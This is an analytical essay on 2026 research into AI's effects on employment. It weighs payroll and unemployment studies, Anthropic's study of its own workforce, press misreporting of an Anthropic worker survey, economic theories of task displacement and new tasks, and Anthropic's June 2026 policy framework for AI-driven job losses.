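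A gap of 19% means that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell 19% relative to less exposed ones, not that 19% of those in exposed jobs lost them. Suppose employment in both groups starts at 100. If it rises to 110 in less exposed occupations and falls to 89 in exposed ones, the gap is 19%. The gap is also 19% if exposed employment stays at 100 while the other group grows to about 123, in which case no jobs have disappeared.

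The revision also weakened the case against AI in some respects. As 冷眸 explains, the gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, and part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. After improvements to the data processing, the results that adjust for each company's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of statistical model. This sensitivity weakens the case most, because the comparison within companies was the best answer to the objection about overhiring. In July, Chandar (2026) had already described the findings to the California Senate as "Correlations, not causal" in *AI and Labor Market Trends*.

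The newest study of graduates, by Fairlie and Wu, finds no effect of AI on unemployment. It covers Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were entering the labor market. Unemployment in this group is always nearly 2 points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree.

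They then added people who said they wanted a job but were not actively searching for one. This raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but there was again no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work is more common. That could point to a cause other than AI. For example, companies may find it harder to train beginners who aren't in the office. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still saw their gap after excluding jobs where remote work is common.

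These results can be reconciled. A computer science graduate who sells phones because she can't find a programming job isn't counted as employed in an exposed occupation, so she adds to the gap in the payroll data. But she has a job, so she doesn't raise graduate unemployment. Young people may be losing access to the careers they trained for while still finding work. Fairlie and Wu's sample also includes relatively few recent graduates in any one month, which makes small increases in unemployment hard to detect.

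Other research is just as divided. According to Fairlie and Wu, the studies that find sizable declines include those by Tucker and by Westby, Modestino and Cheng, while those that find limited effects or other explanations include work by Liu and Webber, Emanuel and colleagues, and Frank and colleagues. Companies told Anthropic of few layoffs but less hiring, which fits the payroll data better than it fits the graduate unemployment figures.

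### McCrory's explanation

In July 2026 Peter McCrory updated the comparison of unemployment rates with newer government data and, Lichtenberg reports, again found that exposed workers had not fared worse than others. There were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age with a job was close to its highest level in decades. But McCrory also said that hiring of young workers in exposed roles had softened over the past year, and that official projections to 2034 show slower growth for technical writers, data entry workers and customer support staff. According to TechInformed, the government projects that employment of computer programmers, the most exposed occupation, will fall by 6% over ten years.

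McCrory attributes the absence of job losses to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities, meaning that AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. Every occupation on the government's list includes tasks that Claude does not handle. Complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their mistakes. He adds that people who know their field well succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it goes wrong, so AI makes expertise more useful instead of replacing it.

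Some economic theory supports this. In a model by Gans and Goldfarb that Massenkoff and McCrory cite, the tasks in a job depend on one another, so a failure in one spoils the rest. When AI does most of the tasks well, the worker's remaining tasks become more important, and employment might change only once AI does all of them.

But employers can cut staff without automating any job completely, for example when faster tools let one accountant do the work of two. Jagged abilities explain why an occupation doesn't vanish. To explain why it doesn't shrink, McCrory must also assume that employers have found other uses for the time saved or haven't reorganized yet. His point about expertise could be bad news for beginners, because they have the least expertise.

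Lichtenberg argues that if companies were replacing entry-level consultants, lawyers and analysts as fast as Amodei had warned, McCrory's data should already show exposed workers falling behind. This is only partly true, because the data would show junior staff who had lost their jobs but not people who never got one, and Amodei had expected companies to cut hiring first. McCrory also allows that the future could be very different if AI begins to automate innovation, though he doesn't expect that soon.

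### What the unemployment rate leaves out

In the United States, people without work generally count as unemployed only if they have looked for a job in the past four weeks. Anyone who did even an hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. Several kinds of harm that respondents feared would therefore not change the unemployment rate of exposed workers.

| What happens | Effect on the unemployment rate of exposed workers | Where it could show up |
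|---|---|---|
| A programmer loses her job and looks for another | Rises | Unemployment, insurance claims |
| A graduate looks for a first job | None, because he has no previous occupation | Graduate unemployment |
| A graduate takes a job in a shop instead | None | Payroll records by occupation |
| An illustrator loses half her clients | None | Hours and income |
| A translator gives up looking for work | None | Share of people in work |
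| An accountant goes without a raise | None | Wages |

Even people counted in the unemployment rate stay in it only until they find new work. In a YouGov survey for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in July and August 2026, about 3% of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). If each of them was out of work for three months, AI would have raised the unemployment rate by only about 0.2 points on average over those three and a half years. If they had all come from the most exposed quarter of workers, that group's rate would have risen by about 0.8 points, still too little for Massenkoff and McCrory to detect reliably.

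So both results could be right. But the 3% figure is uncertain, because it represents fewer than 40 people and workers don't always know why they lost a job. A survey of workers may also miss people who have given up looking for work. About 9% said that AI had helped them get a promotion or advance in some other way, and about 6% had taken a job that did not exist before AI.

AI could also hold down pay without reducing employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used Anthropic's usage data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Since $4,800 is about 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, the figure seems to mean that pay is 6.7% lower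 than it would otherwise have been, not that raises are 6.7% smaller.

Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, interpret the result as companies keeping the gains from AI while holding down wages. The pattern across income groups makes this hard to accept without more evidence. The decline was 24.3% among service workers and 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners saw no significant effect. One would expect roughly the opposite if AI were the cause, because well-paid office workers use it most. Low-wage workers' pay also rose unusually fast after the pandemic, and part of the later slowdown may be the end of that rise. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in their 2025 paper that employers adjusted the number of young workers they employed much more than those workers' pay.

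Working hours are harder to study because contracts often fix them for employees, and freelancers can lose hours without any record. The visual effects artist whose small projects disappeared would still count as employed in any week with a few hours of paid work.

### Anthropic's own workforce

On October 16, 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own staff by Wilmers and colleagues, who suggest in their introduction that the company could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. They drew on employment records, logs of AI use, surveys, hiring scorecards and 17 long interviews with employees, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* from 华尔街见闻.

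*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of junior employees in technical departments had fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025, and their share of new technical hires from 27% to 9%. Advertisements for junior positions dropped especially sharply after December 2025.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) rightly stresses that these are shares of a growing total. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and had more technical jobs than before. If it had 100 technical employees at the start, 21 would have been junior. If its technical departments then grew by more than half, 14% of the new total would be more than 21 people. Anthropic may therefore employ more junior technical staff than it used to. However, the number of junior hires fell unless total technical hiring at least tripled.

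There is some direct evidence that AI contributed. 华尔街见闻 reports that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Teams that relied heavily on Claude found that it could do much of the routine coding and debugging. But a company that has become rich and famous can also attract more experienced applicants, so it would probably have hired a smaller share of beginners even without AI.

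The other widely quoted result, six hours of agent work for every hour an employee worked, covers only interactive agents, which employees direct themselves. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. The six-to-one ratio doesn't mean that agents do six sevenths of the company's work, because one engineer can run several agents at once, some of their output is of little use, and an hour of an agent's time may produce more or less than an hour of a person's. In interactive sessions, agents also spent about 80% of the time waiting for a human to respond.

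A better test of what agents add is a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted them with 74 who had not. The adopters then added much more code, and their colleagues deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times, so some may have started just as a big project began. The comparison also measures output rather than hiring, so it can't show that agents caused the decline in junior hiring.

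Outside researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The newspaper noted that Anthropic might soon sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares benefits if investors believe its product can do the work of many employees.

Most employers differ from Anthropic in ways that affect the result. Anthropic's staff build the models, know how to use them and feel pressure to use them for everything. Much of their work is programming, where AI is strongest and mistakes are relatively easy to find. A hospital or an insurer will probably change more slowly and may never change as much.

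Anthropic's growth also protects its employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that when Claude took over writing short texts for the company's website, the team responsible moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Few other companies have new work like that to offer. If a company's technical hiring stayed at 100 people a year, a fall in the junior share from 27% to 9% would mean 18 fewer junior hires a year.

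## How the report was received, and the claim that it points to more jobs

Most writers who covered the April report focused either on people gaining from AI while fearing it, or on programmers worrying more than teachers. Several got figures wrong, and at least one read the survey as a sign that AI will create jobs.

### What journalists and analysts stressed

*The AI workplace paradox* (2026), which the technology magazine CIO published two days after the report, is about workers' fear of losing their jobs to the same tools that make them more productive. Thomas Randall of Info-Tech Research Group contrasted the survey, which he said measured what people experience now, with forecasts from Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum, which estimate how many existing tasks AI could do in theory. His description fits the survey's productivity results better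 than its job threat results, which include people who only expect AI to replace their role soon.

Randall also said that people who can do new things with AI seem to view it more favorably than people who only do their old work faster. He advised companies to introduce AI in ways that extend what their staff can do. This may be good advice, but it goes beyond the published results. Massenkoff and Huang found more worry among people with larger speedups, but their article doesn't compare people who gained scope with those who gained speed. The two groups can also overlap, since a programmer might use AI both to work in a second language and to finish sooner.

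Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, was more concerned about beginners. Documentation, basic coding and routine analysis are very exposed to AI, and people learn a profession by doing them. If AI does them instead, companies have less reason to hire juniors, and "the path into the job" disappears. The damage would take years to show. A company that halves its junior hiring in 2026 saves money at once, but around 2031 may have only half as many people with five years' experience. Gogia also doubted that faster tasks mean less work, because every extra draft needs approval from managers who were already short of time. He gave no data for either point, though the first fits the payroll evidence on young workers in exposed occupations.

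Cát Tiên's article for the Vietnamese newspaper Lao Động, *Anthropic reveals concerns about rising jobs in the technology industry*, led with software engineers being more worried than teachers. The English headline is probably a translation error, since the article is about fear of losing jobs. The comparison is only one example that Massenkoff and Huang picked from their chart, and their text gives no percentage for either occupation.

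The Decoder paid more attention to who had answered and to the worries of creative workers. It also noted that Anthropic had not measured whether anyone's side project succeeded, and advised some skepticism about the respondent without a technical background who now called himself a full-stack developer.

The National CIO Review's *Increased AI Exposure Is Changing Perceptions of Job Security and Productivity* describes the link between speed and worry as a clear upward trend, but the chart is U-shaped because the people AI had slowed down were also more worried. The title also claims that perceptions are changing, which interviews from a single week can't show.

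### Misreported figures

On the day the report came out, the news site Blockchain.News published two articles about it, one minute apart according to the site's timestamps. According to the earlier one, *Anthropic Research* (2026), 62% of respondents were optimistic that AI would raise productivity and create job opportunities, while 48% worried about displacement and inequality. Anthropic reported neither result. Its report does include the figure 48%, but as the share of people mentioning productivity effects who gained in scope.

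Software probably wrote this article. It gives results by age, such as 70% of 18- to 34-year-olds expecting AI to improve their career prospects by 2030, although the main interview questions didn't cover age. It describes younger respondents as more hopeful, whereas Anthropic found more worry among people early in their careers. It also presents a forecast of 97 million new jobs by 2025 as a future prospect, although 2025 had already ended.

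The article published a minute later is much more accurate. *Anthropic Survey Reveals AI Job Displacement Fears Amid Productivity Gains* (Ellis, 2026) gives real figures but applies some of them to the wrong group. Okoone's *Workers face an AI-driven productivity–anxiety paradox* has a more serious mistake about the one fifth who voiced concern.

| Source | Its version | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|
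| Ellis | Nearly half of respondents gained in scope | 48% of those who mentioned productivity effects, perhaps 28% of all respondents |
| Ellis | Job threat rises 1.3 points for every 10% increase in the tasks Claude automates | It rises 1.3 points for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure |
| *The AI workplace paradox* | 40% of workers said AI sped up their work | 40% of those who mentioned productivity emphasized speed, perhaps 23% of all respondents |
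| Okoone | One in five said automation was already taking over part of their work | About one in five voiced any displacement concern, including for other people or for the future |

The confusion between percent and percentage points changes the result a lot. For an occupation with an observed exposure of 20%, a 10% increase brings exposure to 22%, and the fitted line predicts only about 0.26 points more job threat.

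Okoone's mistake may have come from CIO's article, which says that one fifth were concerned about displacement, "noting" that automation was taking over their job or parts of it. Okoone leaves out the concern and says that one person in five reported that automation was taking over. In the March analysis, only 4% had experienced displacement or seen it happen.

Ellis also shortened the quotation that opens Anthropic's report, dropping the word "eventually" from a software engineer's worry about losing the job. The omission makes the danger sound immediate.

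CIO and others called the respondents "workers". That word covers cleaners and bus drivers as well as programmers, and a survey of Claude users can't show how all of them feel.

### The case for more jobs

Only minor sources seem to have read the survey as a sign of net job creation. The clearest example is the Blockchain.News article with the invented 62%. But someone could make a better case from the real results. More people described gains in scope than in speed, which suggests that AI helps people do more and doesn't just let fewer of them do the same work. Some respondents were starting businesses, which may later hire. Most people who named a beneficiary named themselves, so they may have more money to spend on other people's products. Four fifths voiced no concern about displacement, even though they used Claude and had seen what AI can do.

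A general argument about technology strengthens this case. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, expects a Jevons paradox in office work (quoted in Willison, 2025). The paradox is named after a 19th-century economist who saw that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using for more purposes. Levie thinks most future AI use will be for work that nobody does today, such as software projects that no one would otherwise have started and contracts that no one would have reviewed.

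The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, attributes fear of mass unemployment to the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so whatever AI does leaves less for people. The firm argues that human wants have no fixed limit.

Amodei made a similar argument in May 2026, when he suggested that the last 10% of a job can grow to fill the day. He was appearing with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services. Fortune (2026) called the idea a more comfortable theory than his earlier warnings, but noted that he immediately qualified it because AI is moving faster than past technologies.

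### From new tasks to new jobs

How a gain in scope affects jobs depends on who would otherwise have done the work. If Claude now writes posts for the respondent who couldn't afford a social media manager, the respondent can do something new, but nobody has gained or lost a job. The creative director in Anthropic's trial who stopped hiring a product photographer could also do something new, but in that case a freelancer lost work.

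Levie's argument has the same gap. AI's work gets cheaper, so the Jevons paradox predicts that people will use more AI. Whether they will also use more human labor depends on how much of it each task still needs. Suppose a company's lawyers spend 1,000 hours a year reviewing 500 contracts, or two hours on each. If AI reviews all 10,000 of the company's contracts instead and a lawyer checks each result, the lawyers' work falls to 500 hours if a check takes three minutes, but rises to about 1,670 hours if it takes ten. The company needs more lawyers only if a check takes longer than six minutes.

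Andreessen Horowitz is right that the amount of work isn't fixed. But the total can grow and still leave people with less to do, if machines take all of the additional work and some of the work people do now.

New businesses are better evidence for job creation than new abilities, but a side project doesn't necessarily add a job. The delivery driver with the online shop counts as one employed person both before and after the shop opens. If the shop does well enough for him to quit, his old employer may hire another driver, which adds a job unless the shop took its customers from a competitor. Many of the entrepreneurs in the interviews also worked alone. Claude may be doing the advertising and bookkeeping they would otherwise have hired a first employee to do, though some could not have started without Claude.

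The other two results are even weaker evidence about the number of jobs. A person can benefit from AI by going home earlier, which creates no work for anyone else. And the four fifths who voiced no concern include people who never discussed the subject and people who feel safe because they are about to retire.

### Tasks for machines and tasks for people

Economists have a more exact way of asking whether new work makes up for lost work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that go either to people or to machines. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary of their paper, gives the example of a shirt company that has to decide who or what will do the design, knitting, accounting and sales. Apart from shifts between industries and some smaller adjustments, the effect of new technology on the demand for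 labor is roughly:

Change in demand for labor = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

The displacement effect is the work people lose when machines take over their tasks. The productivity effect is the extra work people get in the remaining tasks when lower costs raise sales. The reinstatement effect is the work people gain from new tasks that they do better than machines.

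Suppose a shirt company has 100 workers and installs machines that do the work of 30 of them. Shirts become cheaper and sales rise by 20%, so the company needs 84 workers instead of 70 for the tasks that people still do. If it also starts a made-to-measure service with 10 workers, it ends up with 94, six fewer than it started with. If the new service needs 20 workers instead of 10, the company ends up with 104.

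In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, a scope gain can be closer to displacement than to reinstatement, even though scope gains and reinstatement both involve new tasks. When a person who can't program has Claude build an application, a machine does the old task of programming, though a person still decides what the application should do. The Anthropic team that moved from writing website texts to writing prompts and tests for Claude is a better example of reinstatement.

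In this framework, new tasks for people always raise the demand for labor, but there may be too few of them to offset the work lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their paper to slower productivity growth, slower creation of new tasks, and faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing. Anthropic didn't ask respondents whether they do paid work that did not exist before AI, and a forecast based on the interviews would need that information.

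Output can also grow without any clear change in employment. In April, Fortune (2026) described an analysis in which output accelerated sharply in the industries that use AI most, while their employment growth stagnated. Employment trends were similar in industries that use little AI. Job gains and losses may have cancelled out in the industries that use AI most, or companies there may not have changed their staffing yet.

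### From fear to fewer jobs

Some readers drew the opposite conclusion. Rocking Robots, a technology site, argues that "workers already know what the data shows" and that policymakers and employers should not ignore this. But the data show where people use Claude, not where jobs are disappearing. Frequent flyers may likewise worry more about plane crashes than people who rarely fly, however safe flying is. Anthropic makes this misreading easier by calling observed exposure "our measure of AI displacement risk" in the report's introduction.

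Even if respondents' fears were accurate, they wouldn't show whether the total number of jobs will rise or fall, because respondents spoke about their own roles and not about openings elsewhere. The two invented scenarios below assume that roughly 5% of respondents, or about 4,000 people, reported a job threat, and that 2,000 were building a business. Anthropic's article doesn't give the second number.

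| | Scenario with more jobs | Scenario with fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened roles that disappear | 5% of 4,000 = 200 | 30% of 4,000 = 1,200 |
| Businesses that survive | 20% of 2,000 = 400 | 10% of 2,000 = 200 |
| Jobs per surviving business, including the owner's | 2 | 1 |
| Jobs created | 800 | 200 |
| Net change | +600 | −1,000 |

Every figure Anthropic published is compatible with AI either adding or removing jobs overall. The interviews show that some people lose jobs and some start businesses because of AI, but not which is more common. The figures also exclude people outside the survey, such as a web designer who loses customers to these new businesses or a graduate who can't find work.

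### Anthropic's interest in the result

In January, an Axios article on an earlier Anthropic study noted that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary to attract users and investors. Both halves of the April report serve that interest, because large productivity gains are a reason to buy Claude, and programmers' fear that it will replace them suggests that it is good at programming. The least welcome result for Anthropic would have been that AI made little difference to most people.

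Readers should therefore be most careful with choices that make AI's effects look large in either direction, such as calculating the average productivity score only from people who gave a clear sign of a gain or a loss.

Investors were among the readers. Ellis puts Anthropic's valuation at $380 billion in February 2026 and ends by recommending that traders watch the company. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI* that by June Anthropic had announced it was moving towards a public sale of shares.

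Massenkoff and Huang do not appear to have hidden unwelcome results. They wrote that some people found AI stifling or felt that their employer had imposed it on them, and they acknowledged the limits of their sample. But Anthropic controlled every step, from the questions to the final text. Outsiders would need the transcripts, or at least a sample without identifying details, to check how Claude sorted the answers. Anthropic has since run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage data. A similar arrangement for the interviews would address much of this objection.

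In a June news report that WOKV carried, a critic named DeVaan, who has studied the donations of the ultra-rich, said of Anthropic, "The fox can't guard the henhouse." She wants governments to do their own research on the benefits and harms of AI instead of leaving it to the companies.

### The June 2026 policy framework

On June 10, 2026, seven weeks after the report on the interviews, Anthropic (2026) published proposals for how the U.S. government should respond if AI puts people out of work. They cover three levels of disruption, with the national unemployment rate, then 4.3%, as the main trigger.

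| Unemployment | What Anthropic expects at this level | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Normal headline figures, but skills lose value faster than workers can adapt | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, tax credits for companies that retain staff, training tied to employers |
| About 10% | Disruption on the scale of a recession | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job, rules on the pace of displacement |
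| Above historical peaks | Record output alongside lasting unemployment | Longer income support; possibly a basic income, public funds with stakes in AI, and new taxes |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. If a bookkeeper went from $60,000 a year to $40,000 and the insurance covered half the difference, she would receive $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, with good results in the United States and less encouraging ones in Canada and Germany. It supports rules that slow displacement only if they apply to every company, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors.

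The headline of Huamani's article, that Anthropic "just proposed taxing itself", is too strong. Anthropic lists levies on AI use among possible revenue sources for the highest level, where it says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies", though it says it is willing to pay its fair share. In an essay published the same day, Amodei went a little further, suggesting that taxes on "relevant companies" could pay for a basic income.

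Anthropic doesn't claim in the framework that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. It cites economic models whose predictions range from modest growth to a doubling of output with collapsing wages, and it leaves open whether AI will bring new kinds of work that people can get. It thinks the outcome depends partly on employers, who can use AI to produce the same output with fewer people or to do more with the people they have. It rightly relies on payroll and labor market studies, rather than the interviews, for evidence that AI may already be affecting young workers.

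The national unemployment rate is slow to reflect the harms that respondents feared. A rise of 1 percentage point among the most exposed quarter of workers would add only 0.25 points to the national rate. Unemployment in that quarter would have to rise by 20 points to lift the national rate from 5% to 10% on its own. A recession can also push unemployment to 10%, as one did in 2009. Anthropic recognizes that people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, and recommends that governments also watch wages, underemployment, the share of people in the labor force and labor's share of national income.

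Anthropic concedes that data from one company "cannot tell the whole story". It asks for better-funded statistical agencies, a government unit to track AI's effects, and a legal requirement for AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their systems and what happens to the workforce. It also committed $200 million to a fund for research on AI's economic impact and on policies it considers promising. The reporting requirement would help independent research more than the fund would, because researchers who depend on the fund would be taking money from a company with a stake in their findings.
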